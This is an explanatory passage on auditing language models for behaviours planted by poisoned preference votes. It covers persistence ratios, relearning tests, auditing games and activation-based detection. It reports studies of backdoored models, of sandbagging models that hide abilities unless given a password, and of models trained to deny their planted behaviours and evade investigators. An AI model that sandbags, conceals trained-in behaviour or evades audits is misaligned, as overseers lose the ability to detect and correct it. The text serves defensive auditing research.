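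At rung 4, reviews left out faults in 12% of cases before tuning, 17% after the poisoned tuning and 16% in the clean control, so most of the rise came from tuning on ordinary feedback. A team without controls would have mistaken that rise for spread. The remaining difference from the reversed model is 1 point, with an interval from −2 to +4, so the team can't tell whether the votes had a small effect here or none.

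The team then breaks down by subject the 75 extra promotional answers on rung 3 across the five seeds. Fifty concerned four subjects close to cooking, such as restaurants and kitchen equipment. On those subjects, the poisoned models promoted products about 6 percentage points more often than the reversed models. On the other 36 subjects, the difference was 0.35 points, with an interval that includes zero.

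The team can conclude that the votes caused strong near transfer and some far transfer, mainly to subjects related to food. It hasn't shown spread to unrelated subjects, but it can't rule it out. Because the team noticed the pattern only after seeing the answers, it should repeat the comparison with new prompts. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.85% would take about 8,600 answers from each version of the model.

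## How can a tester show that a behaviour is gone, or find one nobody predicted?

In the invented olive oil study, the team tested the model straight after the poisoned tuning, looking for behaviours they had named in advance. A developer preparing a release may face two harder tasks. If it has retrained a poisoned model on clean data, it must measure how much of the planted behaviour is left. If it suspects poison but doesn't know what the poison rewarded, it must first find the behaviour.

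For a known behaviour, a tester can measure how much of the poison's effect remains, then check whether the behaviour comes back unusually fast with a little more training. Searches for unknown behaviours are much less reliable. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an automated investigator examine 56 models with planted behaviours. With only chat access, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts, and the best extra tool raised this to 58%.

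### How much of the effect survived?

Measuring persistence takes three models with the same starting point. One gets only the poisoned tuning, another gets the poisoned tuning and then clean training, and the third gets only the clean training. If $r$ is the rate of the behaviour in each model,

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{r_{\text{poison, then clean}} - r_{\text{clean}}}{r_{\text{poison}} - r_{\text{clean}}}.$$

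A ratio of 1 means clean training removed none of the effect, and 0 means it lowered the rate to the clean model's. Suppose a poisoned model promotes products in 60% of its answers before clean training and 8% after, while a model with clean training alone does so in 1%. The ratio is $(8-1)/(60-1)$, or about 0.12.

The same figures look less reassuring in log-odds. The poison raised the log-odds of the behaviour from −4.6 to 0.4, and clean training lowered them to −2.4, so 43% of the shift remains. The model seldom shows the behaviour, but a fairly small increase in the log-odds could make it common again.

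The ratio is unreliable when the poison had little initial effect. Suppose the true rates are 2% after poisoning, 1.5% after clean training and 1% in the clean model, which gives a ratio of 0.5. With 1,000 answers per model, chance typically moves each rate by 0.3 or 0.4 points. If the tester measured 1.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, the ratio would be 1.2, as if clean training had strengthened the behaviour. It's then better to report the numerator alone, with its interval.

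The denominator can also be zero when clean training promotes the behaviour. In the olive oil study, ordinary feedback raised the share of phone reviews that left out faults from 12% to 16%. If poison alone had also raised it to 16%, the denominator would be zero, even though the poison had added four points. The tester could then divide by the rise over the starting model instead.

### The study behind the ratio

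In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) devised the original ratio to measure whether good behaviour survives later training. He used four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, acting as agents with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without giving the new dose. A safe agent asks for it, but before the extra training, one of the models guessed.

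Plaut collected 3,888 transcripts by running 27 models on 144 such tasks, and had two models score each transcript for safety and for helpfulness. He then used DPO in two rounds, the first favouring safer transcripts and the second more helpful ones. He used half of the tasks for training and half for testing, with three random splits. The model that scored a run's training data never scored its test results, so an agent couldn't do well just by learning one judge's quirks.

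Plaut found that, on average, 84% of the safety gain survived the helpfulness round at both of the $\beta$ values he tried. Individual results ranged from 64% to 105%. The highest had an interval from 81% to 138%, so it isn't evidence that the second round improved safety. When he reversed the order of the rounds, only 11% and 4% of the helpfulness gain survived, and both intervals included zero.

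This is close to the missing experiment of training on clean preferences after poisoned ones, because both rounds used preference data. In Plaut's data, helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated with safety scores, so the second round put little direct pressure on the models to become less cautious. The mathematics of preference tuning also implies that a behaviour should survive training on judgements that neither favour nor penalise it. But by the same reasoning, the safety training should not have changed helpfulness, and it did. Plaut can't explain the results or rule out that his helpfulness training was ineffective.

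The planted behaviour was also much stronger than one a voter could produce, because every pair in the first round rewarded it and the tests used the same kind of task. A habit learned from 200 votes among 10,000 might disappear far more easily.

### Removed, or only suppressed?

A low rate at the end of clean training may not mean the behaviour is gone. Some backdoors in Llama 70B disappeared early in clean training and returned as training continued, so a tester should measure the rate at several checkpoints. If the rate is still changing at the last checkpoint, the final ratio depends on when training stopped.

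The tester should also measure how often the behaviour occurs with the exact trigger, with altered versions of it and with no trigger. After some of the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*, testing only altered triggers would have been falsely reassuring.

A model that passes all these tests may still have kept most of what it learned from the poison. To check for this with a *relearning test*, the tester trains copies of the retrained model and the clean control on fresh poisoned examples, and counts how many each needs before the behaviour reaches a chosen rate. Suppose both models show the behaviour 1% of the time at the start, and the control needs 37 examples to reach 30%. If the retrained model needs only eight, clean training had suppressed the behaviour but left much of the learning in place. If it also needs about 37, the tester has found no sign that any of the learning remains.

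This comparison is only fair if the two models start at similar rates. Suppose each fresh example adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the behaviour. A retrained model that still shows the behaviour in 8% of answers would then reach 30% after about 16 examples, while a model starting at 1% would need about 37. The higher starting rate would explain this whole difference, even if the retrained model kept no hidden learning.

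The clean control matters just as much. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained some models to *sandbag*, or hide what they can do during a test, by doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a single correct demonstration of a test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so rapid improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

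The demonstrations also had to come from the test on which the models were sandbagging, because training on other tests didn't restore the hidden performance. If planted habits work in the same way, training on new examples about running shoes might not bring out a suppressed habit of recommending olive oil. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be unusually easy to restore, and a hidden ability differs from a planted habit.

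A tester can also continue training the model on ordinary data and see whether the behaviour returns. This would have revealed the Llama backdoors that pirate training had only hidden.

### Searching the data for what it rewards

When nobody knows what the poison rewarded, the preference data is a natural place to start. *What's In My Human Feedback?* describes a method that uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks complicated data into features, many of which people can name. The method learns how the two answers in a pair tend to differ, such as whether one uses emojis, and finds which differences predict the raters' choices. It also lists the differences that the data could teach a model to favour or avoid. If no pair differs in its use of emojis, the raters' choices can't show a preference about them.

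An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten plain-language concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six widely used datasets. Among other approaches, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns a dataset into a list of written principles that people can inspect for bias, and *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* looks for unknown preferences in automated judges.

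A short summary of a whole dataset will probably miss a small attack. Two hundred malicious votes among 10,000 can all favour one brand and still account for very little of the overall pattern. Running the method separately on each subject or group of voters would make the brand more likely to appear. It still wouldn't reveal pairs like those that trained models to mention elephants, because those pairs contained no visible feature to describe.

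#### Testing an explanation by rewriting answers

A feature that predicts the raters' choices may not be what the model learned to value. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on reward models by changing the answers.

1. A language model compares a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and proposes a feature that might explain the gap, such as a numbered list.
2. Another prompt adds the feature to the low-scoring answer and removes it from the high-scoring one, while changing as little else as possible.
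3. The reward model scores both rewritten answers. The explanation passes if the first score has risen and the second has fallen.

Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of the plausible explanations GPT-4o proposed passed both parts of the test. He and colleagues then trained smaller models on the results of earlier tests, and 38% to 48% of those models' explanations passed. A tester should therefore treat a plausible account of what a reward model scores highly as a guess until rewriting confirms it.

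OpenAI's goblin audit compared existing answers instead of rewriting them, so it couldn't separate creature words from general playfulness. Rewriting reduces this problem, but the model doing the rewriting may change more than it should.

*DynaCF* (2026) uses similar rewrites to measure how far a preference depends on surface features such as formatting or tone. Let $m$ be the gap in reward between the preferred and rejected answers, and $m'$ the gap after a rewrite has neutralised such a feature in the preferred answer. The change is

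$$\Delta = |m - m'|,$$

and if $m'$ is negative, the reward model has switched to the other answer. For example, a gap that falls from 0.8 to −0.3 has changed by 1.1, and the reward model now prefers the rejected answer. However, *DynaCF* assigns a sensitivity of zero to any pair for which it has no valid rewrite. A tester who borrows the method should record such pairs as untested, because zero makes them look safe.

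For a model trained with DPO, the tester can use the reward implicit in the model's own probabilities. If $y_f$ is an answer with the feature and $y_0$ the same answer without it, the reward for the feature is

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_f\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_f\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)}\right].$$

This measures how much more the tuning raised the likelihood of one version than of the other. Like any forced-choice score, it doesn't show how often the model will produce the feature. It also covers only features that a person or model has proposed, as all rewriting tests do.

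### Comparing what two models are inclined to write

The simplest way to look for an unknown change is to give the same broad prompts to the models from before and after tuning and read their answers. But readers would usually miss a behaviour that appears in one answer in 1,000. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing *logits*, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token. Logits show changes even in words that neither model would write.

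They run both models on about 1,000 ordinary web texts. They list the 100 tokens whose scores tuning raised the most at each of the first 30 positions in a text, then count which tokens are listed most often. They applied this to a public copy of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to believe that reward models have 52 biases. The resulting list contained words related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language.

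A list of words only suggests what to investigate, though. The model believed that reward models favour chocolate in recipes and penalise a certain feature of Kotlin code, but both words appear on the list in the same way, so the list doesn't show which is favoured and which is penalised. Kocher and colleagues also matched the words to biases they already knew. Someone without that knowledge could see "chocolate" and not know what the model did with it.

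The choice of texts also affects the result. One bias concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and such words appeared only when the team used Spanish or multilingual texts. A search of English web pages could miss a behaviour planted in another language or in an unusual kind of document.

With poisoned votes, comparing the model before and after tuning would also reveal everything it had learned from honest users. A control model trained only on honest votes would let the developer exclude those changes, but a developer who doesn't know which votes are malicious can't train one. The developer could instead split voters into two groups, train a model on each group's votes and compare the two models. If the attackers were mostly in one group, their brand might stand out. This suggestion is untested, and attackers with accounts in both groups would defeat it.

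### Looking at the model's internal activity

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured a model's activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference. They translated this average into related words. They also added it to the model's activations as it wrote, which exaggerated whatever the fine-tuning had taught.

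An automated investigator given these results identified the general aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 models, after at most five exchanges with each. Without the results, it identified the aim in 39%, even with 50 exchanges. One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and the investigator recognised this preference from the activations alone.

Those models had trained only on narrow data. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the investigator's average score fell to a level that meant it had, at best, a vague idea of the subject. Even one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the traces considerably, and ordinary chat tuning left few or none. Malicious votes among thousands of honest ones would be far more diluted. *Diff Mining* performed better in similar tests, but the most diluted mixture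 in those tests still had one fine-tuning example for every two unrelated texts.

#### Probes and persona vectors

A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one for deception, a tester records activations during honest and deceptive answers and fits a weighted sum that separates the two. In experiments by Taylor and colleagues, such probes correctly detected deception in one sandbagging model on many tests, but they also raised false alarms on honest models that had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives.

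Testers can also train probes on feedback itself. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* uses probes on a tuned model's activations to estimate what feedback an answer would have received, then compares the estimates with the real feedback. A mismatch could show that the model had learned something other than what the raters meant. It wouldn't reveal poison directly, because malicious votes are part of the feedback the model was supposed to learn.

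A *persona vector* is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait. A tester finds it by prompting a model to show a trait, such as flattery, then prompting it to avoid the trait, and subtracting the second set of average activations from the first. If preference tuning moves the model along this direction on ordinary prompts, the model may have become more flattering. This could be an easy way to check for the broad changes of character on rung 4 of the ladder of distance, but it only detects traits for which the tester has built a vector, and it's poorly suited to finding a specific false claim, such as one about the Federal Reserve.

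Vectors of this kind can also create false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues built one from honest and dishonest answers and added it to models' activations to make them reveal their planted behaviours. The investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on those confessions.

### What happened in blind auditing games

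In an *auditing game*, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. This tests a method more fairly than applying it to a behaviour the tester already knows.

| Game | Investigators | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four teams of people | Differed between teams | Three teams found the hidden objective |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | One team, 160 hours of work | Prompts and activations | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
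| The same, second phase | The same team, 80 more hours | Further training as well | 2 of 5 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Chat only | 35.5% of attempts succeeded |
| The same | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |

Of the four teams in the game run by Marks and colleagues, the one that failed was the only one without access to the model's parameters and training data. This suggests that developers are better placed than outsiders to find planted behaviour, but four teams and one model are too few to show how much the access helped.

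Taylor and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, made the task harder by including honest models. In the first phase, their investigators missed one of the two sandbagging models and accused all three honest ones. They classified one of the five models correctly, whereas guessing would have averaged two or three. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked natural, while the honest models' strange habits looked suspicious. Being able to train the models helped the team find the sandbagging model it had missed, but didn't help it clear the honest ones.

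#### Fifty-six models and one automated investigator

AuditBench allows many more attempts because a program investigates the models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some models learned their behaviour by imitating conversations that showed it, and others learned it from documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all the models not to admit to their behaviours. The program ended each attempt with ten guesses about the model's behaviour, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

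The best tool gave the model the beginnings of many texts outside the usual chat format and collected its continuations. Another made the model write the user's side of a conversation. This worked very well on a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The investigator rarely found that behaviour by chatting, but when the model wrote the user's messages, it invented people who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator succeeded with this tool in 14 of 16 attempts on a model trained only on the assistant's side of each conversation. Preference tuning also trains only the answers, so the tool might work there too.

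How the models were trained not to confess greatly affected the investigator's success. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviours from documents and were then trained to imitate evasive answers. It succeeded in only 22.2% on models that had learned them from conversations and were then trained with KTO, and on these no tool raised the success rate more than about two percentage points above chatting alone. KTO probably hid the behaviours better because it penalised confessions as well as rewarding evasive answers.

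The investigator also didn't always make good use of its tools and evidence. It never tried a basic text-completion tool in two-thirds of the attempts that offered one. In another case, its summaries described a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator mistook this for flattery. More capable investigators might do better with the same tools.

Behaviours caused by poisoned votes could be easier or harder to find than those in AuditBench. Voters don't normally train a model to deny what it has learned, which should make the behaviour easier to find. But in the AuditBench models that learned from conversations, 3,000 demonstrations made up half of the training data, and most of these models showed the behaviour strongly. A few hundred votes would leave a fainter behaviour, which should be harder to find.

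The scoring also makes the investigator look better than it would in a real audit. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the investigator couldn't falsely accuse a clean one. Nine wrong guesses also carried no penalty, though a real developer would have to follow up all ten. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) comes closer to a real audit by using an automated auditor that can answer that a model has no hidden behaviour. But the auditor's instructions also tell it to name the single most likely behaviour even on weak evidence, which may encourage false accusations. The subtitle of *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), *Automated Auditor Elicitation Can Be Sensitive to the Context the Auditor Is Given*, suggests that an auditor's result may also partly reflect what its operators told it.

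### Why a failed search doesn't prove absence

How much a failed search should reassure a developer depends on how often the same search finds behaviours that are there. Let $q$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has a planted behaviour, and $s$ the chance that the search would find it. If the search never accuses a clean model, the probability after it finds nothing is

$$\frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s)+(1-q)}.$$

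Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance of poisoning. If a search then finds nothing, that estimate would fall to about 14% at AuditBench's chat-only success rate of 35.5%, to just under 10% at the best tool's rate of 58%, and only to 16% at the 22.2% rate on the hardest models.

Repeating a search helps less than one might expect, because some behaviours are almost invisible to a particular method. If five attempts were independent, each with a 35.5% chance of success, all five would fail only 11% of the time. But on one model that argued against regulation of AI, the investigator succeeded in only one of 16 attempts by chatting. It succeeded in 15 of 16 when it could also make the model continue answers that another program had begun, so changing the method helped far more than another dozen attempts with the old one would have.

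A developer can measure how often its audit finds poisoned behaviours by planting some. The auditors' colleagues could poison 20 copies of the model, each with a different behaviour, using about as many votes as a real attacker might cast. They would mix these with 20 clean copies, some of which have harmless oddities, and the auditors would examine all 40 without knowing which were poisoned. If the auditors found every planted behaviour, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the audit catches at least 86% of behaviours like those. It would still know little about kinds of behaviour that nobody had thought to plant.
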